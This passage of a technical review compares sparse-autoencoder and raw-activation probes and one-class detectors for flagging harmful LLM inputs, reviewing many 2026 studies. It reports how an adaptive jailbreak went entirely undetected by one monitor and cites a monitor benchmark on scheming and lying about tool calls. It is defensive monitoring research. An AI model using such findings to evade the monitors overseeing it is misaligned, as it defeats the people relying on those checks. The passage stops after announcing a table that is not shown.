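Pooling barely helped in Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent, where the model seems to gather the relevant information at the end-of-turn token. Smith and colleagues think this is why they did not see the benefit Anthropic had reported. They expected attention probes to do well on their task too, but did not test them.

Probes for the same concept can learn different signals depending on the pooling rule. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts at a single layer. The last-token direction is nearly orthogonal to the directions found after max-pooling raw activations, and removing it leaves the others essentially intact. A comparison between a max-pooled SAE probe and a last-token raw probe may therefore reflect a difference in signal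 as well as in basis.

### How much of the gain comes from the sparse basis

In tests by OpenAI and by Kantamneni and colleagues, taking the maximum over tokens helped SAE probes but not raw-activation probes. The SAE basis therefore gives an operator a usable way to pool over tokens before anyone has labelled any texts.

Most of the measured gain over raw probes seems to come from limiting the raw probes to a single token. In Kantamneni and colleagues' test, five of the eight extra wins, or about 60%, disappeared when the raw probes could also use the whole text. That share is a rough estimate because it rests on a few datasets and ignores the size of each win. Nobody has made the same calculation for OpenAI's tasks, since Tillman and Mossing did not train an attention probe. But their prompted probes, which used raw activations from one token, matched or beat the SAE probes, so reaching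 that accuracy did not require the sparse basis.

The Rakuten result does not fit this explanation. Goodfire classified each token separately, so its SAE probe gained nothing from pooling over a text. Yet that probe beat the attention probes, including one that took SAE features as input.

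## Whether better dictionaries close the gap

Probes on raw activations outperformed methods based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in most comparisons that used labelled training examples. This could reflect a weakness of sparse bases in general or only of the particular SAEs that researchers tested.

If a sparse probe with a correct dictionary still lost to a dense probe on new data, the basis would be causing the gap. If a better-trained dictionary closed the gap with the same labels, layer and number of latents, the cause would be poor training. Nobody knows a real language model's true features, so researchers either repair SAEs on real models and check whether probes improve, or build artificial activations from features they choose.

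### How a dictionary loses a signal

A dictionary may lack the relevant feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. The most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. Four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents, all explained 71% of the variance in these activations. But TopK recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

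A sparse autoencoder can fail to learn a latent for a rare feature because omitting it barely raises the training loss. A feature of size 1 that is active on one token in 100,000 adds at most 0.00001 to the average squared error. Concepts that matter to a safety monitor may well be this rare in ordinary text.

The training text may also contain a concept in only one form, as with the "living room" latent that missed the French phrase. Kantamneni and colleagues tested translations into 15 languages, and the latent was more active on the English than on any translation. More suitable text can help. Google DeepMind closed about half of its gap by fine-tuning on chat data.

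In feature absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some of the inputs the general latent should cover. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent that should respond to all words starting with S but responds only to the short ones.

To see how this can hurt a detector, suppose a model represents "weapon" as a direction g and "nerve agent" as a direction s, both of length 1 and at right angles. Every mention of a nerve agent is also a mention of a weapon, so it produces the activation g + s. A dictionary whose latents match g and s needs both to be active to reconstruct this. If the nerve-agent latent points along g + s instead, it can reconstruct the activation by itself while the weapon latent stays off. The reconstruction is equally good and uses one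 active latent instead of two, so training for sparsity favours this arrangement.

A sparse probe trained on prompts about guns and knives would rely on the weapon latent and miss prompts about the nerve agent. A probe on raw activations with weights g would detect them, because g·(g + s) = 1. A probe on the SAE's reconstruction could detect them too, so absorption alone cannot explain why Google DeepMind's reconstruction probes did worse on new data.

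### Newer designs

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. For each design, they used the sparsity level that gave 16-latent probes the best average AUROC. Later designs generally reconstruct activations more accurately for a given number of active latents, but probes trained on them were only slightly better. This trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the spread between designs.

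They also found that SAEs with more active latents made better probes. This could be because sparsity itself reduces accuracy, or because these SAEs also reconstruct activations better.

On artificial data, an SAE's design can greatly affect how many features it recovers. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 features equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a closely related design that sets the number of active latents per batch instead of per input, recovered only three features. It still explained about two-thirds of the variance, so the failure was hard to detect from its reconstruction score.

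*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used more realistic artificial data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a more general one does, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". Of the designs tested, Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite reconstructing poorly. The first part of a Matryoshka SAE's dictionary must reconstruct the activation without the rest, which pushes general concepts into the early latents. Another design, which picks its latents one at a time, improved its reconstruction without learning the true features.

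No design was perfect, and SAE probes did poorly on this data, as they do on real models. Every concept in the data is a direction by construction, so concepts without a direction cannot explain the failure. Better training might not remove it entirely, because the SAEs had only 4,096 latents and could not give each of the 16,384 features its own. This size was chosen deliberately to reflect real SAEs.

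### Masking tokens during training

If absorption happens because features occur together, breaking up those combinations should reduce it. Narayanaswamy and colleagues replaced a random 30% of tokens with "..." before running text through the language model, then trained the SAE on the resulting activations with its usual loss. They used Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and on Gemma 2 2B.

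With 20 active latents, the score for avoiding absorption rose from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma. Narayanaswamy and colleagues then repeated Kantamneni and colleagues' covariate-shift test on the same eight datasets. Masking raised the SAE probes' average AUROC by 1.48% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma, but probes on raw activations still scored higher on both models.

Masking may partly compensate for extreme sparsity. In the ordinary probing test on Pythia, masking raised the score from 73.5 to 75.6 with 20 active latents. With 160 active latents, the score was 79.6 without masking, and masking added less than 0.1. On Gemma, masking raised the ordinary probing score by four points with 40 active latents but slightly lowered the score at the other three sparsity levels. The covariate-shift test used only 20 active latents, so it doesn't show whether masking would still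 help a less sparse SAE on new data.

### Routing around massive activations

Some language models produce very large values in a few activation entries at a few tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the activation variance in the middle layers of ten models.

When one direction carries most of the variance, a bad SAE can still score well on explained variance. If the direction carries 99% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but misses 30% of the remaining variance leaves only 0.3% of the total unexplained. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance while missing 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. In three models they examined, a standard SAE also used about 63 of its 64 active latents on the dominant direction at tokens with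 massive values.

Their repair, called bypass, subtracts the dominant direction from each activation, trains the SAE on the remainder and adds the direction back to the output. They tested it with probes for the sentiment of film and product reviews, the topic of news stories and the emotion in short texts. All the probes used averages over up to 64 tokens. The table gives the mean percentage accuracy on the four tasks for five of the eight models in this test.

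| Model | Standard SAE, 20 latents | Bypass SAE, 20 latents | Standard SAE, 100 latents | Bypass SAE, 100 latents | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 75.1 | 74.8 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 78.8 | 79.7 | 82.6 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 82.9 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 79.3 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 86.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.8 | 80.1 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.4 |

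With 20 latents, bypass changed accuracy by less than one point on every model. On Qwen, it cut the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction by a third, but probe accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, which could be chance. When probes read only the last token, however, accuracy on Pythia-160M rose from 55.9% to 61.8%.

Using more latents helped far more than the repair. Across all eight models, the dense probe led the bypass probe by 4.2 to 7.1 points with 20 latents and by 0.9 to 3.5 points with 100. The information about these labels is therefore spread over many latents. Whether this is because the labels depend on many cues or because the SAE split a few concepts into many pieces cannot be determined from the probing scores alone. All the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts, so the experiment did not test whether bypass helps on new kinds of data.

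### A safety probe on altered prompts

In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) examined SAEs rather than repairing them. They looked at how SAE codes change when a prompt changes but the request stays essentially the same. For example, they put "The office window was closed before lunch" in front of a sentence about concert tickets and compared the active latents at the same word in both versions.

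They also trained probes on the sparse codes of 1,200 harmful and harmless prompts, then applied the probes, with weights and threshold fixed, to altered versions of 300 test prompts. In the table, overlap is the number of latents active in both the original and altered prompts divided by the number active in either, averaged over 27 SAEs. The other columns show how often the alteration changed the probe's decision.

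| Alteration | Overlap of active latents | Changed decisions, Gemma 3 4B | Changed decisions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.38 | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Distracting instruction | 0.36 | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| Instruction to restate and answer | 0.39 | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Label or other formatting | 0.38 | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Extra punctuation | 0.69 | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Replaced words | 0.78 | 4.6% | 5.5% |

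Adding a sentence to a prompt replaces a large part of the sparse code, but the probe still performs nearly as well. Its AUROC was 0.941 on Gemma and 0.919 on Llama for the original prompts, and no alteration lowered it by more than 0.015. The amount of the code that changes is also a poor predictor of how many decisions change. On Llama, extra punctuation changed almost as many decisions as an irrelevant sentence, although it left far more of the code intact.

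The probes gave nonzero weight to 415 latents on Gemma and 862 on Llama, even though their training penalised extra latents. This is more evidence that current SAEs don't capture harmfulness in a few latents. But Mei and Ma did not test a raw-activation probe on the same prompts. The added text changes the raw activations too, so that probe might have changed its decisions just as often.

### Random and untrained dictionaries

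A sparse code gives a probe thousands of candidate features, and some will match a label by chance. To measure how much the learned directions contribute, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. One control fixed the decoder's directions. Another fixed the encoder's directions, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. A third, looser control let the decoder's directions move slightly from their random starting points.

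The test used the single best latent for each of several concepts, including professions, languages and news topics. In the main comparison, the controls reached an accuracy of 0.69 and fully trained SAEs reached 0.72, where guessing gives 0.50. With 225 active latents on Gemma 2 2B, the random decoder matched the trained BatchTopK SAE at 0.70, and the random encoder reached 0.65.

The random encoder is the most informative control for a detector, because a probe on the sparse code never uses the decoder. The trained SAE beat guessing by 0.20, and random directions with suitable thresholds beat it by 0.15, or three-quarters as much. Most of the trained SAE's advantage therefore came from having many thresholded features and labelled examples for choosing among them.

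*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar result with a dictionary that needs no SAE training because it comes from the language model's unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into next-token scores. On four datasets with Gemma 3 4B, 50-feature probes on this one dictionary matched probes on separately trained SAEs at three of four places in the model. The language model learned the matrix during its own training, so the dictionary is not random, but the result shows that a probe can do as well without an SAE's learned directions.

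Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method. The tasks may be too easy to separate good dictionaries from poor ones, since even a crude feature can detect the vocabulary of a news topic. The probing score may also be a poor measure of whether an SAE has found the right features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests such scores on artificial data with known features. According to Delisle and Tan, it finds that several of the scores are noisy or fail to track how well an SAE recovers those features.

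These controls are stronger evidence against the SAEs than against sparse bases in general. If an SAE's learned directions are barely more useful than random ones, the fact that it performs worse than a dense probe is weak evidence about how well a correct dictionary could perform.

### Tests with the true dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues attributed SAEs' failure on new combinations of concepts to the dictionary. Their data was artificial, so they could test the true dictionary. When they used it to search for the best sparse code for each input, they recovered the concepts almost perfectly at every scale they tried. In this setting, then, the failure came from training rather than from the sparse basis.

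In theory, a correct dictionary could beat a linear probe. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a nonlinear method needs about 920 activation entries to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 entries, which falls between the two. These estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude because the formulas leave out constant factors. They also apply to recovering all the concepts, whereas a detector needs only one label. Google DeepMind's dense probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly from 3,584 entries, so at least that label was easy to read linearly.

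The evidence from real activations is encouraging but narrow. On Pythia-70M, which has only 512 entries per activation, searching for each code separately with a dictionary learned from the data beat raw-activation probes. It was the only method trained without labels to do so. On Gemma 2 2B, the same approach beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets, but this is a weaker result because it was compared with SAEs rather than raw activations. Learning the dictionary remains the obstacle. On artificial data, an older method that alternates between finding codes and updating the dictionary learned better directions than SAEs when there were few concepts, but both failed when there were many.

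## Detectors fitted only to normal data

All the probes compared so far learned from labelled examples of what they should detect. An operator has no such examples for a kind of harm that nobody has seen yet, so the probes' results do not establish how well sparse codes work in that case.

The most detailed comparison on language models comes from Chen and colleagues at ETH Zürich (September 2026), who built two detectors on SAE features and compared them with detectors fitted to raw activations.

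### Local sparsity

A typical input activates about 100 of an SAE's 16,384 latents. This alone does not make normal data easy to describe, because different inputs activate different latents, and together they may use thousands. Chen and colleagues rely on a stronger property, local sparsity, which means that similar inputs activate mostly the same latents. To define it, take a safe input x and all the safe inputs whose codes lie within a distance r of its code. Then collect every latent that is active on at least one of them. Local sparsity holds if this collection is small on average compared with the dictionary:

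s_loc = E | ⋃ φ(x′) | ≪ d

Here φ(x′) is the set of latents active on a neighbour x′, the union runs over all neighbours, and d is the number of latents. Suppose 50 solutions to maths problems activate 100 latents each. If no two solutions share a latent, the union has 5,000 members. If all of them share 80 latents and draw the other 20 from a common pool of 120, the union has only 200 members, so a detector for maths solutions can ignore the rest of the dictionary.

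As evidence of local sparsity, Chen and colleagues counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance in the SAE codes of safe data. On LLaMA3-8B, the full set of codes needed 72 components. A typical cluster of similar inputs needed 22, using only the latents most often active in that cluster. The figures for Qwen3-8B were 43 and 20. Raw activations would also vary less within a cluster than across the whole dataset, but the comparison does not include them. It therefore supports local sparsity without showing that a detector needs an SAE to benefit from it.

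### FREQMASK-KM

The simpler of the two detectors, FREQMASK-KM, has no trained parts beyond the SAE and a clustering step:

1. **Encode.** Take the activation at the last token of the model's own response and compute its sparse code z.
2. **Cluster.** Use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the safe codes into 50 to 200 clusters. The centre μ of each cluster is the average of its codes.
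3. **Mask.** Count how often each latent is active on safe data and keep only the most frequent ones, between 25 and 400 depending on the model.
4. **Score.** Find the centre nearest to the new code and add up the absolute differences from it over the kept latents:

s(x) = Σⱼ |zⱼ − μⱼ|, summed over the kept latents j

For example, suppose the detector keeps three latents and the nearest centre is (2, 0.5, 1). A response with strengths (2.2, 0.4, 1) scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3, and one with strengths (4, 0, 1) scores 2 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.5.

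The mask discards latents that are rarely active on safe data, including those a person might expect to matter most. For example, FREQMASK-KM would exclude a latent for nerve agents. Harmful responses activate nearly the same remaining latents as safe responses in the same cluster, with a median overlap of at least 0.94 on every model. The detector therefore works mainly by detecting unusual activation strengths in common latents.

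The mask is also the same for every cluster, despite the emphasis on local structure. When Chen and colleagues instead gave each cluster its own mask, built from that cluster's most frequent latents, the average AUROC on the five larger models fell from 0.904 to 0.790.

### LEARNEDMASK-LORA

The other detector, LEARNEDMASK-LORA, starts from clusters too but scores an input by how badly the SAE reconstructs it. For each cluster, training looks for a small set of latents from which the SAE can still rebuild that cluster's activations. It then fits a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small correction to the encoder and decoder that applies only in that cluster. The score of a new activation x is

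s(x) = ‖x − D_c(m_c ⊙ E_c(x))‖

where E_c and D_c are the corrected encoder and decoder of the nearest cluster c, and m_c sets the latents outside the cluster's mask to zero. An activation that looks like the rest of its cluster has a small error, while one that needs other latents has a large error.

Scoring the reconstruction error makes the detector depend on the raw activation again. Chen and colleagues also whiten the error before taking its length, as in a Mahalanobis distance. A good result for LEARNEDMASK-LORA is therefore only partly evidence for the sparse basis.

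### Results on six language models

The six models are Qwen2-1.5B, Ministral-8B, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B, GPT-oss-20B and Gemma 4-26B, all tuned to follow instructions. For each one, Chen and colleagues collected about 206,000 safe examples, which consisted of maths, code, general knowledge, everyday instructions, the harmless parts of two safety benchmarks and the model's refusals of jailbreak attempts. They fitted the detectors to 80% of this data and kept the rest for testing. The roughly 314,000 harmful examples came from BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (hateful language) and HarmBench (jailbreaks made by eight methods).

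Taking safe examples from the same benchmarks as the harmful ones makes it harder for a detector to succeed only by recognising a benchmark's style. But it also makes the test easier than deployment in one respect, because the normal data already include refusals of the same eight kinds of attack.

The table gives averages over the five larger models. The AUROCs weight the three harmful categories equally, as do the TPRs.

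| Detector | Reads | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREQMASK-KM | Sparse code | 0.904 | 0.472 |
| LEARNEDMASK-LORA | Sparse code and reconstruction error | 0.909 | 0.615 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Raw activation | 0.893 | 0.477 |
| Gaussian mixture model | Raw activation | 0.903 | 0.607 |
| Linear probe trained with labels | Sparse code | 0.986 | 0.943 |

The better SAE detector and the better raw detector score almost the same on both measures. Three other methods on raw activations did worse. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, averaged 0.858. CVDD and Deep SVDD, which train a network to pull normal data towards one or more centres, averaged 0.692 and 0.491.

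An SAE detector had the highest one-class AUROC on four of the six models, but neither of the two SAE detectors was reliably better than the other. FREQMASK-KM led on Ministral and LLaMA3, LEARNEDMASK-LORA on Gemma and Qwen2-1.5B, and the Gaussian mixture on Qwen3 and GPT-oss. Taking the better SAE detector for each of the five larger models gives an average AUROC of 0.918, and taking the better of Mahalanobis and the Gaussian mixture gives 0.915.

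Labels made a far larger difference than whether the detector read sparse codes or raw activations. At a 5% false positive rate, a labelled linear probe on sparse codes caught about 94% of harmful examples, while the best one-class detector caught 62%. A labelled linear probe on raw activations caught 85%. When Chen and colleagues used a two-layer neural network instead, it caught 94% from either input, as one would expect if the SAE's encoder merely supplies a nonlinear layer that a linear probe lacks. Training details also mattered, since removing the constant term from the sparse probe lowered its catch rate from 94% to 79%.

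### How much comes from the sparse basis

Comparing the variants that Chen and colleagues tested can separate the effect of the basis from that of the rest of the design. The results are again averages over the five larger models.

| Score | Reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest centre, with a trained network (CVDD) | Raw activation | 0.692 |
| Distance to nearest centre | Sparse code | 0.806 |
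| Sum of absolute differences, no mask | Sparse code | 0.860 |
| Sum of absolute differences, mask (FREQMASK-KM) | Sparse code | 0.904 |
| Mahalanobis distance within each cluster, mask | Sparse code | 0.830 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one Gaussian | Raw activation | 0.893 |
| Gaussian mixture model | Raw activation | 0.903 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.692 to 0.806 to the representation, but the lower score may be due to CVDD's trained network, since Deep SVDD trains a similar one and did no better than chance. Running plain k-means on raw activations would have isolated the effect of the representation. Either way, both density models on raw activations score well above 0.806, so the sparse code supplied nothing that a suitable detector on raw activations lacked.

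Most of the remaining gain comes from the mask, which raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 on GPT-oss and from 0.766 to 0.856 on Gemma, but by at most 0.01 on the other three models. Chen and colleagues construct an example to show how a mask can help. One common latent separates safe from harmful inputs perfectly, while many rarer latents switch on at random, equally often in both groups. Each random latent adds a little noise to the distance. As their number grows, the total noise hides the useful difference and the AUROC falls towards 0.5. A mask that keeps only the common latent restores it to 1.0.

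The most informative comparison would run the same density model on SAE codes and raw activations. Mahalanobis distance does not change under an invertible linear transformation, so any difference would have to come from the SAE's nonlinearity or from the information it discards. Chen and colleagues came closest with the version that fits a separate covariance matrix to the masked codes in each cluster. It averaged 0.830, but comparing it with the raw version is not fair, because the raw version estimates one covariance matrix from all the safe data. The covariance estimates within clusters also seem to have been unstable. On four of the five larger models, the strongest of the three stabilising constants they tried worked best, so an even stronger one might have done better.

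They report neither a single-Gaussian Mahalanobis distance nor a Gaussian mixture on sparse codes. The mixture would be practical, since their version needs only one variance per latent in each cluster. Their results support the claim that SAE detectors can match raw-activation detectors, but without such a test they don't show whether the sparse basis itself improves detection.

### Settings chosen with harmful examples

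These detectors learn only from safe data, but their designers still had to choose settings, and they used harmful examples to do it. Chen and colleagues selected the settings of every method, separately for each model, by AUROC, which cannot be computed without anomalies. They describe no separate validation set for this choice. An operator with only normal data could not repeat it, and for FREQMASK-KM a wrong choice can be costly:

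| Model | Change | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | From 50 clusters to 100 | 0.914 | 0.768 |
| Qwen3 | From 200 kept latents to 50 | 0.915 | 0.378 |
| Gemma | From 50 kept latents to 200 | 0.820 | 0.549 |
| LLaMA3 (jailbreaks only) | From layer 25 to layer 24 | 0.956 | 0.799 |

The layer was the only major setting that Chen and colleagues chose without looking at detection scores. When they later compared layers on three models, their choice was the best of those they tried on LLaMA3 and GPT-oss, but on Gemma, layer 12 reached 0.963 on jailbreaks, compared with 0.828 at the chosen layer. On LLaMA3, scores dropped sharply between neighbouring layers. This may be because they trained a new SAE for each layer but kept the same cluster count and mask size, which may suit layer 25 in particular.

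The raw baselines were tuned in the same way but had fewer configurations to try. For the Mahalanobis distance, only the stabilising constant had much effect on the ranking. The smallest of five values worked best on every model, so the best value may lie below the range tested. The search for the Gaussian mixture covered five cluster counts and two ways of starting the fit. FREQMASK-KM had at least 15 combinations of cluster count and mask size, and on GPT-oss a choice of SAE as well. Switching to a sparser SAE on GPT-oss raised its AUROC from 0.832 to 0.900.

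One such decision changes the overall ranking. The adapters in LEARNEDMASK-LORA improved results on four models but worsened them on Qwen2-1.5B and GPT-oss, so Chen and colleagues switched them off for those two. With the adapters on, the GPT-oss result would have been 0.818 instead of 0.919, and the average over the five larger models would have been 0.889, below both raw density models.

### New attacks and new harmless topics

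Chen and colleagues tested FREQMASK-KM against an adaptive jailbreak, which keeps adjusting the text added to a harmful request until the model complies. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 requests with LLaMA3 and 47 of 50 with Qwen2-1.5B. The detector flagged none of them at its deployment threshold.

Chen and colleagues do not claim robustness to attackers who adapt, which they treat as a separate threat from new but fixed attacks. However, the attack optimised only against the model's refusals, so for the detector it was just an unfamiliar jailbreak. A one-class method should have an advantage over a labelled probe in that case. They did not test the raw-activation detectors on this attack, so the failure is not evidence against the sparse basis in particular.

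Unfamiliar harmless text can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. Chen and colleagues tested detectors on two harmless collections absent from the normal data. One was HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and the other was a set of ordinary requests for help. They measured AUROC with these texts among the normal inputs and counted how many of these texts scored above a threshold set to flag 5% of familiar safe text. The "after" columns show results after a calibration step with labelled examples.

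| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | New harmless text flagged before | New harmless text flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 92.0% | 0.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 73.0% | 1.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 83.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.969 | 12.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 62.2% | 2.6% |

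Before calibration, FREQMASK-KM rated the harmless text as more suspicious in more than half of harmless-harmful pairs on three of the six models. LEARNEDMASK-LORA did no better overall, with AUROCs between 0.308 and 0.476.

Raw activations have the same weakness. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combined a safety classifier trained on labelled conversations with a Mahalanobis detector fitted to the classifier's activations on safe conversations. They tested the combination on seven kinds of misbehaviour absent from the training data, such as scheming and lying about failed tool calls. With a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the classifier alone caught 38.8% of the misbehaviour and the combination caught 44.8%. On jailbreaks, the classifier caught 46.3% and the combination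 64.7%.

The gain came with false positives on unfamiliar data. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the combination flagged 98.4% of them, while the classifier alone flagged none. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's normal data cut this to 7.6% without lowering the average share of misbehaviour caught. This fix requires no harmful examples, but someone must first notice the new domain and confirm that it is harmless.

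### Calibration with labelled examples

The repair that Chen and colleagues propose does use harmful examples. It replaces the score s(x) by

g(x) = a_c · s(x) + b_c

where c is the cluster nearest to x. Logistic regression chooses a and b for each cluster from labelled examples. Where a cluster has few or no examples, a penalty keeps its values close to a pair fitted to all clusters together. The correction has to differ between clusters, because stretching or shifting every score by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged.

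The calibrated detector works because harmful text and new harmless text tend to fall in different clusters. Between two and nine clusters hold half of all the harmful examples, and between one and three other clusters hold half of the new harmless ones. The detector can therefore separate much of the harmful text from the new harmless text by learning which clusters are associated with harm. This makes it a detector trained on labelled examples, although it needs fewer of them than the main probe did.

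Calibration also made the Gaussian mixture on raw activations perform well, though not quite as well as the SAE detectors. Over the five larger models, the calibrated averages were 0.983 for LEARNEDMASK-LORA, 0.973 for FREQMASK-KM and 0.951 for the mixture. This is the clearest advantage for SAE detectors in the study. One plausible reason is that clusters of sparse codes separate harmful topics from harmless ones more cleanly, though the detectors also differ in how many clusters they use.

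Chen and colleagues used 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data, or about 3,100 and 540 labelled examples. That is nearly as many as the 4,046 examples Google DeepMind used to train its near-perfect dense probe on harmful intent. The natural comparison is therefore a probe trained from scratch on the same amount of labelled data, which the study does not include. FREQMASK-KM's AUROC rose to between 0.730 and 0.892 with only about ten labelled harmful examples. However, the harmless test texts came from the same two collections as the calibration examples, so a third new topic could cause the same false alarms again.

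### What the sample-size theorem proves

With 16,384 latents to learn about, one might expect a one-class detector to need an enormous amount of safe data. Chen and colleagues prove a bound for FREQMASK-KM that addresses this worry. It compares the detector fitted to n safe examples with an ideal version fitted to unlimited safe data. Under certain conditions, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the two disagree on at most a share η + L·ε of safe inputs, where

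ε = ρ + √(2s / (nπ)) · (v + B √(2 log(4K/δ)))

Here K is the number of clusters, π is the share of the data in the smallest one, and s is the largest number of kept latents that vary within any cluster. The constants v and B limit how far codes spread around their centre, and L measures how many safe inputs score close to the threshold. When codes are locally sparse, meaning that few latents vary within each cluster, s is small and the detector needs less data.

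The total number of latents, d, appears in a separate condition, which ensures that the detector keeps the right latents:

n ≥ 8 log(4d/δ) / γ²

Because of the logarithm, going from 16,384 latents to 262,144 raises the required n by only about a fifth when δ is 0.05. The gap γ, the difference in frequency between the last latent the mask keeps and the first it drops, matters much more. On LLaMA3 and Qwen3 the mask keeps 400 latents. Their frequencies lie between 0 and 1, so neighbours in the ranking are at most 1/400 = 0.0025 apart on average. With a gap of that size, the condition requires about 18 million safe examples, but the experiments used about 165,000. The theorem therefore probably doesn't cover these two models as tested, though the detector may still work well because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

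The bound also includes ρ and η, the errors that k-means makes in placing the centres and assigning new inputs to them, and the proof does not show that they are small. The proof takes K and the mask size as given and assumes an SAE trained on separate data, whereas Chen and colleagues trained theirs on the same pool of safe examples. Even the ideal version of the detector will miss harmful inputs that look normal on the kept latents.

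### SAID on image classifiers

Image classifiers provide a second way to test sparse codes without labelled anomalies. The normal data are the classifier's training photographs, usually from ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes. The anomalies are pictures of other things. A detector can also check whether an image is typical of the class the classifier predicts for it.

SAID, a detector introduced by Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, works this way. They train a separate TopK SAE at each of four layers and store the average code μ of every class. For a new image with code z and predicted class c, the score at one layer is the cosine similarity

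cos(z, μ_c) = z·μ_c / (‖z‖ ‖μ_c‖)

SAID averages this cosine similarity over the four layers and flags images whose average is low. Cosine similarity compares only the relative strengths of the latents, so doubling every latent would not change the score. If a class average is (3, 1, 0), then (6, 2, 0) has a similarity of 1 to it and (0, 1, 3) has a similarity of 0.1.

The table gives averages over eight collections of unfamiliar images. The classifiers are a transformer (ViT-B/16) and an older convolutional network (ResNet-50). Each baseline figure is the best among seven existing detectors on that measure.

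| Classifier | AUROC, SAID | AUROC, best baseline | TPR at 5% FPR, SAID | TPR at 5% FPR, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.924 | 0.894 | 73.6% | 66.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.896 | 0.893 | 69.5% | 70.7% |

SAID's clear win on ViT comes mostly from images that look nothing like ordinary photographs: handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, medical scans and close-ups of textures. On the two collections chosen to resemble ImageNet, SAID performed as well as the relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant that subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole. On ResNet-50, SAID did worse than several baselines on both collections.

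SAID differs from the baselines both in using sparse codes and in using four layers instead of only the last. To check the effect of the extra layers, Karmacharya and colleagues also gave two of the baselines raw activations from intermediate layers. The nearest-neighbour detector improved more than SAID did, but the relative Mahalanobis distance did not improve consistently and sometimes got worse.

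This control shows that intermediate layers contain useful evidence and that a detector can use it without an SAE. Karmacharya and colleagues report the improvements but not the resulting scores, so the control does not show which basis is better at the same layers. They conclude that SAID is still stronger in absolute terms, but the results they cite give the nearest-neighbour detector only the last layer. That version scores 0.05 AUROC below SAID on ViT, and the extra layers would close some or all of that gap. The cleanest test would be to apply SAID's own score, cosine similarity to the class average, to raw activations at the same four layers.

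SAID's codes are also not very sparse. At the two later layers of ViT, each image activates 384 of the 2,048 latents, which is half the number of entries in the raw activation. Allowing more active latents improved detection up to about 448, so extreme sparsity does not seem to be what helps SAID.

### Tests at a single layer

Two related studies use only the classifier's final representation, so the effect of the basis isn't mixed with the effect of using different layers. One of them, *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026), takes the latents most active for an image's predicted class and compares how activation strength is distributed over them in that image with the average distribution for the class. On ViT-B/16, this detector had an average AUROC of 0.873, just below the 0.876 of the relative Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, but it caught slightly more anomalies at a 5%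 false positive rate (59.0% against 56.6%). On Swin-T, another transformer, it did worse on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.860 against 0.884.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, come closest to isolating the effect of which directions are used. They use an SAE only to pick directions. For each class, they take the 16 most active latents, project raw activations onto those latents' dictionary directions, and compute a Mahalanobis distance in that small space. They add this distance, at half weight, to the score from a standard Mahalanobis detector on length-normalised activations. Other sets of directions can replace the SAE's without changing the rest of the method. The table gives AUROCs on the two collections that most resemble ImageNet.

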